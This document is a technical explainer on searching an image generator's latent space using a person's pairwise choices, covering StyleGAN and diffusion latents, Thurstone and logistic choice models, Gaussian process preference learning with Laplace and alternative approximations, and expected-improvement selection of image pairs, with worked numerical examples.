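# Using a person's pairwise choices to search the latent space of an image generator

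## Searching a generator's latent space for the image a person prefers

An image generator is a trained neural network that turns a vector of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Different codes give different pictures, and the set of all possible codes is the generator's latent space. Someone who wants a particular picture can search for it by trying one code after another and looking at the results. In preference-based search, a program picks the codes, and the person only has to choose the better of two pictures at a time. It is hard to reach a good picture before the person runs out of patience.

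Someone who wants a face for an avatar might ask a text-to-image model for a woman in her forties with glasses and a serious but kind expression. A great many faces fit that description. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) shows that changing only the random noise from which generation starts, which the user doesn't supply, produces drastically different images from the same prompt.

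*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) starts the search when adding words no longer helps. People have a limited vocabulary for pictures, and the space of images has far more dimensions than language does. But someone who can't describe how an image differs from the one in their mind (the paper's example is the view of a childhood street) can still tell when a new image comes closer. The person who wants an avatar may not have a finished face in mind, but they only need to recognise a better one when they see it.

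### What a latent code is

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, the generator used in much of the work on this problem. It makes a face in two stages. First, an eight-layer mapping network turns a vector z of 512 random numbers into a second vector of 512 numbers, w. The synthesis network, s, then builds the picture, starting from a small fixed block of numbers and working up through 18 layers to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At every layer, w sets the scale and offset of the layer's intermediate images. This controls features such as pose and face shape in the early, coarse layers, and mostly colour and fine texture in the last ones.

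Either z or w could serve as the code to search, but the relationship between w and facial features is less warped. Karras and colleagues illustrate why with a training set that contains no long-haired men. The program draws z from a fixed distribution, so every region of z-space has to yield a plausible face, and the relationship between z and facial features has to warp to exclude the missing combination. Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can undo much of this warping.

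They also measured how smooth each space is by taking tiny steps between pairs of codes and adding up how much the picture changed, so a lower total means a smoother space. The total was 412 in the z-space of a conventional generator and about 200 in the w-space of theirs. This matters for a search because a small step in w tends to make a small change in the face, and presumably a small change in how much somebody likes it.

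StyleGAN adds random noise at each layer, which changes details such as the placement of individual hairs but not identity or pose. The search has to fix this noise so that each code always produces the same image. W-space may also contain regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the synthesis network produces poor images, so some 512-number codes may not be worth showing to the person.

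Diffusion models, the other main family of generators, start from an array of random noise and clean it up in steps. At each step, a denoising network estimates the noise in the current array, and the sampling procedure uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner array. Whether the starting noise counts as a latent code depends on the sampling procedure. The original version adds fresh randomness at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to very different pictures.

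Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the injected randomness, so the picture depends only on the starting noise. The same starting noise gave pictures with mostly the same high-level features whether they used 20 steps or 1,000. Blending two starting noises gave a sensible transition between their pictures. Here the starting noise takes the place of w, and the whole chain of denoising steps takes the place of s. A text-to-image model also takes a prompt, which stays the same throughout the search.

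The main practical difference between diffusion models and StyleGAN is the size of the latent code. Many current diffusion models denoise a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels, but even this compressed version is large. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) gives its size as 65,536 numbers for SDXL-Lightning, which is 128 times as many as StyleGAN has.

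The search is also limited to certain codes. Random noise vectors of that size nearly all have about the same length, close to the square root of the number of entries (here 256). Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models*, warn that vectors with other statistics can produce poor or implausible pictures. Doubling a promising code, for example, would probably ruin the picture.

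### The objective

Write g for the preference function, which gives each image a number for how much this person likes it. The search is then for

w* = argmax g(s(w)), over all codes w in the latent space,

that is, for the code whose picture has the highest value. This formulation comes from Nakashima, Yang and Baba (2024), in *SwipeGANSpace*, though Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling*, had already set up the same composition with sliders in place of choices between pictures. It is convenient to fold the two functions into one objective, f(w) = g(s(w)), which is the person's preference as seen from the latent space.

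The two halves of f are very different. The generator s is a file on a computer, so a program can run it any number of times and can make a thousand candidate faces before the person sees any. Nobody has a formula for the preference function g, which exists only in the person's reactions.

Nor does it have a gradient that a program could follow. If both functions were available and differentiable, the chain rule would give the uphill direction in latent space as

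∇f(w) = J(w)ᵀ ∇g(s(w)),

where J(w) collects the derivatives of the picture with respect to the code. Software can compute J for most generators. The other factor is the direction in which the picture itself should change to please this person more, and that is exactly what they couldn't put into words.

The remaining option is to ask the person, and each question takes some of their time. Nakashima and colleagues capped their participants at fifty comparisons per avatar, and Rajagopalan and colleagues also treat fifty questions as typical. Chong and colleagues write that a person's evaluations are "often inconsistent", so some of the fifty answers will be wrong or contradict each other.

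The same formula describes searches that involve no person. Schweiger and colleagues replace g with a reward model, a network that other researchers trained on many people's judgements to predict how much people will like an image. Because no person has to answer, their program can query the model hundreds of times. It finds images that people in general tend to like, though the person who wants the avatar may not like them.

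Developers of many language models also fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The avatar search fits its reward model to one person's choices and changes only the latent code, leaving the generator's weights fixed.

### Why ask for comparisons

Asking a person to rate how much they like each image from 0 to 100 would measure f directly only if their answers were honest and steady. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) lists problems with such ratings. A person's scale drifts, so a 70 at the start of a session and a 70 near the end can mean different things. The first few images anchor the scale. Different people also use different scales, though that matters little when only one person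 answers.

Seeing one face can shift a person's judgement of the next. In *Love at second sight* (2016), sixteen students judged a series of faces as attractive or not. They judged a face more attractive when the one just before it was attractive. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* (2017) reports a similar effect in attractiveness ratings. The effect can also go the other way. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (2026), on impressions of trustworthiness, deals with judgements pushed away from the previous face as well as judgements pulled towards it. Because the direction can vary, a program can't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount.

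These findings show that ratings of single faces shift, but they don't prove that choices between two faces are stable. A person choosing between two faces does at least have a reference face in view, whereas a person rating a single face has to compare it with whatever they happen to remember.

Asking people to compare pictures works better than asking them to score each one if their errors are sufficiently smaller when comparing. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), they often were smaller. The paper also presents the argument that scores must hold at least as much information, since sorting them gives every comparison but the comparisons aren't enough to recover the scores. This argument assumes that people compare two pictures by scoring each one and subtracting, but comparing is a separate act with its own errors.

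*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) makes a stronger case for scores, proving that suitable methods can get more out of them than out of rankings even when every rater's scale is arbitrarily distorted. It considers peer review and similar work, where raters take their time. It makes an exception for quick tasks, where a person's scores may contradict their own rankings and comparing is often easier and faster. Picking avatar faces seems much closer to these quick tasks than to peer review.

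So the person usually compares images, and each answer gives the order of two values of f but not their size. Suppose f is 0, 1.0 and 1.3 for three faces. The person would answer every question the same way if the values were 0, 1.0 and 50. In general, replacing f with any increasing function of f leaves all error-free answers unchanged.

It also leaves w* where it was, so the destination survives. What the search loses is guidance on the way there, since a jump from 1.0 to 50 would be a strong reason to keep going in the same direction, and a jump to 1.3 a weak one. (Choice models win some of this back by assuming that people make more mistakes between faces they like about equally.)

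### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

Even if we could measure f directly for any face instead of relying on comparisons, the search would be hard, because fifty measurements cover almost nothing of a 512-dimensional space. Brochu and colleagues quote a worst-case result. If we assume only that f changes no faster than some rate C, guaranteeing a result within ε of the best value in a d-dimensional unit cube takes (C/2ε)ᵈ measurements. With C = 1 and ε = ¼, that is 1,024 measurements in ten dimensions, and the number doubles with each additional dimension. Practical methods give up the guarantee and work with what is probable.

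The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. A formula called the kernel sets how similar. A common one is

k(w, w′) = exp(−½‖w − w′‖²),

which is 1 when two codes coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Once some readings are in, the process gives a bell curve for the value of f at any code w, with mean and variance

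μ(w) = **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y**,  σ²(w) = 1 − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**.

Here **y** lists the readings, **K** holds the kernel values between every pair of measured codes, and **k** holds the values between w and each measured code. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is 1 far from every measured code and shrinks to 0 at a code with an exact reading.

Bayesian optimisation puts this in a loop. Fit the Gaussian process to the readings so far, use it to choose the next code, take a reading there, and refit. An acquisition function makes the choice by scoring every candidate code. A popular one, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a new reading would beat the best one so far, with any reading that falls short counting as zero:

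EI(w) = (μ − y⁺)Φ(Z) + σφ(Z),  Z = (μ − y⁺)/σ,

where y⁺ is the best reading, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. A code scores well if its predicted value is high, if the prediction is very uncertain, or through some mixture of the two.

In a toy example of the loop, the latent code is a single number, the average value of f is 0, and the meter has read 0 at code 0 and 1.0 at code 2. There are four candidates for the next reading. One of them, code 3, is fairly similar to code 2 (kernel value 0.61) and hardly similar to code 0 (0.01), so its predicted value is about 0.6 times the reading at code 2. The left half of the table shows the predictions from the first two readings, and the right half shows them after a third reading of 1.3 at code 3.

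| Code | Mean | Std. dev. | EI | New mean | New std. dev. | New EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.073 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.160 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.047 |

Code 3 has the highest score in the first round. Code 1 has nearly as high a mean, but its value is less uncertain because it lies between two readings. The data give almost no information about code 6, and this uncertainty alone lifts its score above code 1's. The reading of 1.3 at code 3 then raises the prediction for neighbouring code 4 and lowers the one for code 1, because a smooth curve that climbs faster to the right of code 2 was probably lower to the left. Of these four candidates, code 4 is the next to try.

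All of this assumes that similar codes have similar values. The evidence for this in real generators is mixed. Willis and colleagues tested it on FLUX, a recent text-to-image model, using two reward models in place of a person. They found that the more closely two starting noises pointed in the same direction, the closer the scores of their images tended to be. Schweiger and colleagues, however, found that a fitted model of the objective did not meaningfully improve their search. They attribute this to a noise space too irregular to predict from a limited number of measurements.

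Both findings can be right. Two random vectors with tens of thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so a few dozen readings give almost no information about a new code, however smooth the function is. Assuming smoothness is more useful in a smaller space.

Another problem with the avatar search is that it has no meter. The loop uses readings in two places, as the list **y** in the fit and as the best value y⁺ in the acquisition function, but a person who answers "the left one" doesn't provide either.

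## How comparisons become estimated values

An answer such as "the left one" gives information about the values of f for both images. The person would almost certainly pick the left face if it were much better, and would pick it only by mistake if the right face were better. A choice model gives the probability of each answer for any proposed pair of values. A program can then estimate the values by finding ones that make the person's actual answers likely.

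### Two choice models

The older of the two common models goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that people perceive the value of an image with some error. Someone looking at the image with code v perceives f(v) + δᵥ, where the error δᵥ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They choose v over u when v looks better at that moment, which means

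f(v) + δᵥ > f(u) + δᵤ, or equivalently δᵤ − δᵥ < f(v) − f(u).

The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The probability that it falls below the gap f(v) − f(u) is therefore

P(v beats u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Statisticians call this form the probit. Two equally good images give 50%. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives 76% and a gap of 2 gives 92%.

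The other model carries the names of Bradley, Terry and Luce and uses the logistic curve:

P(v beats u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(v) − f(u)))).

Under the logistic formula, a gap of 1 between two images' values gives a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-valued image, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains that Thurstone's argument leads to this formula if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. The formula also extends to picking one image out of several.

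The two curves are hard to tell apart over most of their range. Thurstone's model with σ = 1.2 gives 72% and 88% for gaps of 1 and 2. But at a gap of 6, the worse image wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 5,000 under Thurstone's. So if someone accidentally clicks a much worse image, the mistake will distort the estimates more under Thurstone's model. The advantage of Thurstone's model is that normal errors are easy to combine mathematically with a Gaussian process, and several exact results below depend on that.

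### What the answers can identify

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two values, so adding 10 to every value of f leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone who dislikes every face can therefore give the same answers as someone who loves them all.

The scale of f is also arbitrary. Multiplying every value and σ by 10 leaves Thurstone's probabilities unchanged. Wu and Gardner (2026) point out in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that the answers therefore can't determine the noise level by itself, and they set it to 1. The answers can be used to estimate how large the gaps between values are compared with the person's noise.

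Error-free answers would reveal even less, because they depend only on the order of the values. They would fit the three faces from earlier equally well whether the values were 0, 1.0 and 1.3 or 0, 1.0 and 50. With σ = 1, the third face beats the second only 58% of the time in the first case, and practically always in the second. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how far apart the values are, provided that the noise is about equally strong for every image.

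Pairwise choices give much better estimates of small gaps in value than of large ones. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) consider a logistic model in which an image's value, f, runs from −5 to 5. When two images are equally good, the curve of win probability against the gap has a slope of ¼, so a small change in the gap visibly changes how often each image wins. At a gap of 10, the slope is about 1/22,000. The better image wins more than 99.7% of the time whether the gap is 6 or 10, and no realistic number of questions could distinguish the two.

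A program can convert the difference between two estimated values into the probability that the person would choose one image over the other, which is enough to find w*. A single estimate has no meaning on its own, so the program can't stop the search when a face reaches a value of 2, or compare one person's 2 with another's.

### From answers to values, step by step

Chu and Ghahramani (2005) combined Thurstone's model with a Gaussian process in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses both their model and their way of fitting it.

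Suppose a person has answered m comparisons among n distinct images. Let **f** be the list of the n unknown values. Before any answers come in, the Gaussian process makes **f** a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix **K**, which holds the kernel values between the images' codes. Chu and Ghahramani use the same kernel as in the previous section with one adjustable number, κ:

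k(w, w′) = exp(−(κ/2)‖w − w′‖²).

A large κ means that similarity fades quickly as codes move apart.

Next comes the likelihood, the probability of all m answers for a given **f**. If the person's errors are independent from one comparison to the next, this is the product of the m separate probabilities,

Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₘ),  zᵢ = (f(vᵢ) − f(uᵢ)) / (√2 σ),

where vᵢ won comparison i and uᵢ lost it. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior, and the result (up to a constant) is the posterior, the distribution of **f** in the light of the answers. The most probable values are the ones that minimise its negative logarithm:

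S(**f**) = −Σ ln Φ(zᵢ) + ½ **f**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**f**.

The sum is large when the proposed values make the actual answers improbable. If the answers were consistent, minimizing the sum alone would push the values of winners and losers apart without limit. The other term prevents this because it grows when values are far from 0 or when similar images have very different values.

Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with no local dips where a program could get stuck. Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a parabola and jumps to its lowest point, finds the minimum quickly. If someone gives contradictory answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values fits all three, but S still has a minimum, where the values of A, B and C are close together.

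The minimum also has a form that is easy to interpret. Each comparison gives its winner a push upwards and its loser an equal push downwards, of size

c = φ(z) / (√2 σ Φ(z)),

where φ is the normal density. The push is stronger if the answer was surprising, given the fitted values. Adding up the pushes on each image gives a list **β**, and the most probable values are **f** = **Kβ**. Multiplying by **K** passes each push on to similar images.

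The method so far gives one best list of values but no measure of their uncertainty, and Bayesian optimisation needs both. The posterior isn't a normal distribution, so there is no simple formula for its spread. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces S with the quadratic function that has the same height and curvature at the minimum. A distribution whose logarithm is quadratic in this way is normal, and here it has mean **Kβ** and covariance (**K**⁻¹ + **Λ**)⁻¹, where **Λ** is the curvature that comes from the person's answers.

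The method also has to choose κ and σ. For this it uses the evidence, the probability of the observed answers averaged over all the functions that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation supplies a formula for this as well,

evidence ≈ exp(−S(**f**)) × |**I** + **KΛ**|^(−½),

evaluated at the minimum, and a program adjusts κ and σ to make it as large as possible.

Finally, the model predicts values for images that the person has never seen. For a new code w, let **k** hold its kernel values with the n images already shown. Its estimated value is **k**ᵀ**β**, so **β** does the work that **K**⁻¹**y** did when there were readings. For two images r and s, shown or not,

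P(r beats s) = Φ((μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + V)),

where μᵣ and μₛ are the estimated values and V is the variance of the difference between f(r) and f(s). The less certain the difference, the closer the prediction moves to 50%.

Chu and Ghahramani tested the predictions on five standard datasets in which a measured quantity determined the winner of each pair, so no answer was wrong. After 100 to 1,000 training pairs, depending on the dataset, the model mispredicted 12% to 18% of new pairs. On three of the five datasets, it clearly beat a support vector machine, an established method for such problems. The smallest test, which is the closest to an avatar search, used 100 comparisons of items with 27 features each, and the model mispredicted 14% of new pairs. That is encouraging, but an avatar search has half as many answers, some of them mistaken, and each avatar's code has 512 numbers.

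### One answer worked through

Take two images whose values both have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.5, set σ = 1, and suppose the person prefers image 1.

There is only one comparison, so **β** = (c, −c). Multiplying by **K** gives

f₁ = c − 0.5c = 0.5c,  f₂ = 0.5c − c = −0.5c.

The gap between them is c, which makes z = c/√2. The push must therefore satisfy

c = φ(c/√2) / (√2 Φ(c/√2)).

Trial and error gives c ≈ 0.434. (At 0.434/√2 ≈ 0.307, φ is 0.381 and Φ is 0.620, and 0.381/(1.414 × 0.620) ≈ 0.434, as required.) The most probable values are +0.217 for image 1 and −0.217 for image 2. They are symmetric around 0 only because the prior has mean 0, since the person's choice gives no information about their midpoint.

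How sure is the gap of 0.434? Before the answer its variance was 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The answer adds a curvature of 0.282, so the variance falls to 1/(1 + 0.282) = 0.780. If the person sees the same two images again, image 1 wins with probability

Φ(0.434 / √(2 + 0.780)) = Φ(0.260) ≈ 60%.

Treating the gap as certain would have given 62%.

Now add a third image that the person has never seen, with correlations of 0.5 to image 1 and 0.2 to image 2. Its estimated value is

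0.5 × 0.434 − 0.2 × 0.434 ≈ +0.13.

A third image that resembles the winner, image 1, more than the loser, image 2, also gets a slightly higher estimated value. Its estimated chance of beating image 2 is 57%. But one answer reduces the uncertainty very little. The standard deviation of the third image's value has only dropped from 1 to 0.99, and even image 1's is still 0.97.

If the person compares the same pair a second time and image 1 wins again, the values move further from 0, to about ±0.36. If image 2 wins instead, both values return to 0, but the variance of the gap still falls, to 0.61, because a split result suggests that the two images are about equally good.

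### Computing cost

Most of the computation goes into solving equations with the matrix **K** and finding a determinant. **K** has a row and a column for each distinct image, and the computation grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the number of images takes about eight times as much computation. Another question about two images the person has already seen only adds one term to S and changes four entries of **Λ**. Chu and Ghahramani confirmed this on a set of 201 documents, where going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons hardly changed the computing time. The computing time of the support vector machine, which treats every comparison as a separate data point, grew roughly as the number of comparisons to the power 2.2.

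Fifty comparisons involve at most 100 distinct images, or 51 if each comparison after the first pairs the previous winner with a new image. A computer handles a matrix of that size almost instantly.

### When the error belongs to the image

Multiplying the m probabilities together assumes that the errors in different comparisons are independent. This is reasonable if errors arise because the person's attention wanders, but not if an error recurs whenever a particular image is shown. For example, a face might have an odd glint in one eye that no neighbouring code produces, which would make it seem slightly worse in every comparison.

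Benavoli shows that the product is then the wrong formula. If x beats both y and z, a single error in x's favor could explain both wins, so they are weaker evidence than two independent wins. For example, Benavoli estimates a person's preferred room temperature from 80 comparisons among 16 temperatures, where each temperature has one fixed error. The product model fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and was far too confident. A model that included a fixed error for each temperature did much better.

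The two models agree if each image appears in only one comparison. They differ most in a search that keeps the best face so far on the screen and compares it with new faces one at a time, because any lasting error in judging that face affects every answer.

### Comparisons as points in a space of pairs

Since only gaps matter, we can also model the gap directly. Define h(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), a function of two codes. If f follows a Gaussian process, so does h, because differences of normal variables are normal. Its kernel is the covariance between two gaps, and multiplying out (f(a) − f(b))(f(c) − f(d)) gives

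k((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c).

Two comparisons are similar under this kernel if their left images resemble each other and their right images resemble each other. If the left image of one resembles the right image of the other, the kernel value goes down.

In the worked example, the kernel between the pair (3, 2) and the judged pair (1, 2) is 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the push of 0.434 gives a predicted gap of 0.347 between images 3 and 2. Subtracting image 2's earlier estimate from image 3's gives the same gap, 0.130 − (−0.217) = 0.347.

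Benavoli shows that the two views are equivalent. Swapping the images in a pair reverses the sign of h, and the gap from x to z equals the gap from x to y plus the gap from y to z. A different kernel on pairs drops the second condition, to allow for people who prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Kayal and colleagues fit h with the logistic model by minimising a sum of penalties for improbable answers plus a penalty on the size of h. This objective has the same structure as S, and its solution is a weighted sum of kernels with one weight per comparison.

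The matrix in this version has one row per comparison. It has half as many rows as **K** for fifty comparisons among 100 different faces, but more than four times as many for all 45 pairings of ten faces.

Preference learning can be treated as classification, where each data point is a pair and the label is "left" or "right". This is convenient because software for Gaussian process classification works without changes, and what researchers have learned about its approximations still applies.

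### Where the Laplace approximation fails

Before the person answers, the probability distribution for the gap between two images (image 1's value minus image 2's) is a bell curve centered at 0. If the person never makes mistakes and picks image 1, negative gaps become impossible. Only the right half of the bell remains, so the curve peaks at 0 but its average is well above 0. If the person's choices are noisy, the cutoff is more gradual, but the curve is still lopsided. The Laplace approximation centers a symmetric bell curve on the peak, which is a poor estimate of the average when the true curve is lopsided.

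With a single comparison we can work out how much this matters. Wu and Gardner show that the exact average has a simple formula in that case. The estimated value of any image w moves by

(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov(f(w), f(v) − f(u)) / √(V + 2σ²),

where V is the variance of the gap before the answer and τ is its mean divided by √(V + 2σ²). In the worked example τ is 0, and the exact averages are ±0.230 for the two images and +0.138 for the third. The Laplace values of ±0.217 and +0.130 are only about 6% too small.

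But σ = 1 describes a very unreliable person, who would pick the worse of two such images about 30% of the time. With σ = 0.1, they would pick the worse image about 4% of the time, and the approximation becomes much less accurate.

| Noise and method | Estimated gap | Std. dev. of gap | Chance that image 1 wins again |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, Laplace | 0.43 | 0.88 | 60% |
| σ = 1, exact | 0.46 | 0.89 | 61% |
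| σ = 0.1, Laplace | 0.30 | 0.42 | 75% |
| σ = 0.1, exact | 0.79 | 0.61 | 94% |

A more reliable answer should increase the estimated gap. The exact gap does grow, but the gap from the Laplace approximation shrinks. The approximation's standard deviation is also too small, so it understates the uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation can also be inaccurate with more data. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) compares methods on 45 comparisons among 25 points on a wavy curve. The exact posterior was strongly lopsided, and the Laplace approximation missed its shape. Across the paper's examples, Laplace tends to understate the uncertainty.

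This is a serious fault in a search, where uncertainty is part of what makes a code worth trying. In the same paper, each method chose which examples to have labelled next in eight classification problems. With Laplace, accuracy often did not improve at all over 90 rounds, and the program kept choosing examples it had already chosen. These tests did not use preference data, but as the pair kernel shows, the underlying problem is the same.

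### Alternatives to Laplace

Expectation propagation also produces a normal distribution, but it matches the mean and spread instead of the peak. It replaces each answer's factor Φ(z) with a bell-shaped one, adjusts these one at a time so that the mean and variance match what the true factor would give, and repeats until nothing changes. For a single answer, the match is exact. With σ = 0.1, it gives the correct mean gap of 0.79 and standard deviation of 0.61, but a 90% chance that image 1 wins again instead of the exact 94%, because it approximates a skewed distribution with a symmetric one.

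Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, checked the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation against long sampling runs. Expectation propagation predicted better and estimated the evidence better than Laplace, and it came surprisingly close to the sampled answer. *A unified framework*, however, finds that expectation propagation tends to overstate the uncertainty, and that the exact posterior did clearly better in six of its eight labelling problems. The two results concern different tasks. An approximation may predict well on given data and still have errors that matter when a program uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask.

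A related method needs less computation because it handles each answer only once, as it arrives. In *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, Ryzhov (2026) computes the exact mean and covariance after one comparison, then uses the normal distribution with that mean and covariance as the prior for the next. Each update takes about as much computation as adding an ordinary numerical measurement. However, every step starts from a distribution that is already slightly wrong, so errors could build up. Ryzhov proves that the estimates still converge if the program picks pairs by a certain randomised method, which includes comparisons between nearby points to limit this build-up.

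It is also possible to avoid the normal approximation altogether. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) identified the exact posterior under Thurstone's model as a skew Gaussian process, a Gaussian process with lopsidedness built in. It has no simple formula for its averages, but a program can draw samples from it in two stages:

1. For each comparison, draw a perceived gap, meaning the true gap plus the person's error. The gaps are jointly normal, except that every one must be positive, because each winner looked better than its loser.
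2. Treat these perceived gaps as readings. Given the gaps, f follows an ordinary Gaussian process, and the usual formulas apply.

Repeating this a few thousand times gives averages and spreads that are accurate enough for practical use. The first stage is the difficult one. If the program drew gaps freely and discarded every set containing a negative gap, it would keep only about one draw in 10¹⁵ with fifty unrelated comparisons. *A unified framework* uses a sampler that calculates in advance which moves keep all the gaps positive, so it never discards a draw. The program can also reuse the same sampled gaps for every new image, which saves time when an acquisition function scores thousands of candidate codes.

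Even so, the Laplace approximation remains common. Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, describe normal approximations as the most widely used approach, even though they ignore the skew. *DT-PBO* (2025) lists the alternatives but uses Laplace and leaves the others to future work.

Researchers use the Laplace approximation partly because it is fast. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) calls expectation propagation more accurate but slower in practice, and Laplace was the fastest of five methods that *A unified framework* timed on 1,000 to 4,500 data points. Speed matters little in a session with fifty answers, though, because all the matrices are small. Convenience probably matters more, since a normal posterior lets researchers use the standard formulas of Bayesian optimisation. *Local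 Preferential Bayesian Optimization* also relies on the normal posterior to estimate the slope and curvature of f.

### Fitting the kernel to a few dozen answers

All these methods need values for κ and the noise, and a short session gives very little information about either. The first answer gives none, because either image is equally likely to win beforehand, so the evidence is exactly ½ whatever the settings. In the worked example, however, the Laplace formula estimates the evidence as 0.50 for σ = 1 and 0.40 for σ = 0.1. A program that maximised this estimate would choose the noisier setting, even though the answer can't distinguish the two.

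Answers give information about the settings only when they bear on each other, so comparisons between faces that have nothing in common add none, however many there are. If the person judges the same pair twice and contradicts themselves, the exact evidence favours σ = 1 over σ = 0.1 by about 6 to 1. If the two answers agree, it favours σ = 0.1, but only by about 1.5 to 1.

If κ is too large, the model treats every face as unrelated to the others, so even fifty answers don't help it predict the value of the next face. If κ is too small, the model smooths over differences that the person cares about and gives confident estimates for faces that the answers barely covered.

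Giving every dimension its own κ lets the data determine which directions in latent space matter, but it can increase errors when there are few comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani tried this on their five datasets. The error rate fell from 12.9% to 10.4% on the dataset with 700 comparisons and 13 features, but rose from 14.4% to 16.6% on the one with 100 comparisons and 27 features. StyleGAN's codes would require fitting 512 values of κ and the noise level to about fifty answers.

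Even with a single κ, the fit can go wrong because the evidence may have more than one peak in κ and σ, although S is convex in the values **f**. Chu and Ghahramani recommend starting the fit from several settings of κ and σ and keeping the result with the highest evidence, which helps only if the evidence is accurate.

Averaging predictions over many plausible settings, drawn by sampling, is safer than committing to one. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes this option. Chu and Ghahramani considered it in 2005 and thought it might be too slow, but with so few answers it takes only modest computation. The averaged predictions reflect the uncertainty about κ, though averaging can't remove it.

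The other remedy is to use information from outside the session. In *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) built a tool for artists who tune simulated fluids by judging example animations. They based its prior on earlier runs of the system and on expert knowledge. An avatar program could likewise learn a reasonable κ from earlier users, and use the new person's fifty answers to learn what they like.

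## Choosing the next pair of images to show

The program should show pairs whose winner it can't yet predict but the person can easily pick. If the model gives one face a 99% chance of beating another, the person will almost certainly choose that face, and the estimates will barely change. If the person finds both faces equally good, they will pick more or less at random, so that choice is no more useful.

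An acquisition function for comparisons therefore has to score pairs of codes instead of single codes. For example, the person may have compared faces A and B with many others, so the model's estimates of their values are fairly certain. Faces C and D may come from parts of the latent space the person has hardly seen.

| Face | Estimated value | Std. dev. |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 |
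| C | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the four values are independent under the model. The person's noise is σ = 0.3, so when two faces differ in value by 0.5, the person picks the worse one about 12% of the time.

### Expected improvement over the best face so far

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) adapted expected improvement to comparisons. Each pair consists of the image with the highest estimated value so far, μ⁺, and the image with the highest expected improvement over μ⁺. The earlier formula gives this expected improvement when μ⁺ replaces the best reading. A has the highest estimated value, and the expected improvement is 0.04 for B, 0.14 for C and 0.08 for D, so the person would see A and C.

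Brochu and colleagues argue that a search needs an accurate model of f only near its maximum. They compared their rule, expected improvement, with one that shows the image whose value is most uncertain, a common choice when the aim is to learn the whole function. On a simulated two-dimensional function, expected improvement did better after 20 comparisons than the other rule after 50. In six dimensions, neither rule got close to the maximum within 50 comparisons.

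They also ran the test with five people, who looked for a target among 38 computer-rendered materials by clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. One image always showed the material with the highest estimated value, and only the rule for choosing the other varied. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which rule was in use.

| Rule for the other image | Trials | Mean clicks to reach the target | Std. dev. |
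|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 50 | 8.56 | 5.23 |
| Highest uncertainty | 50 | 17.87 | 8.60 |
| Random, spread over the space | 50 | 18.40 | 7.87 |

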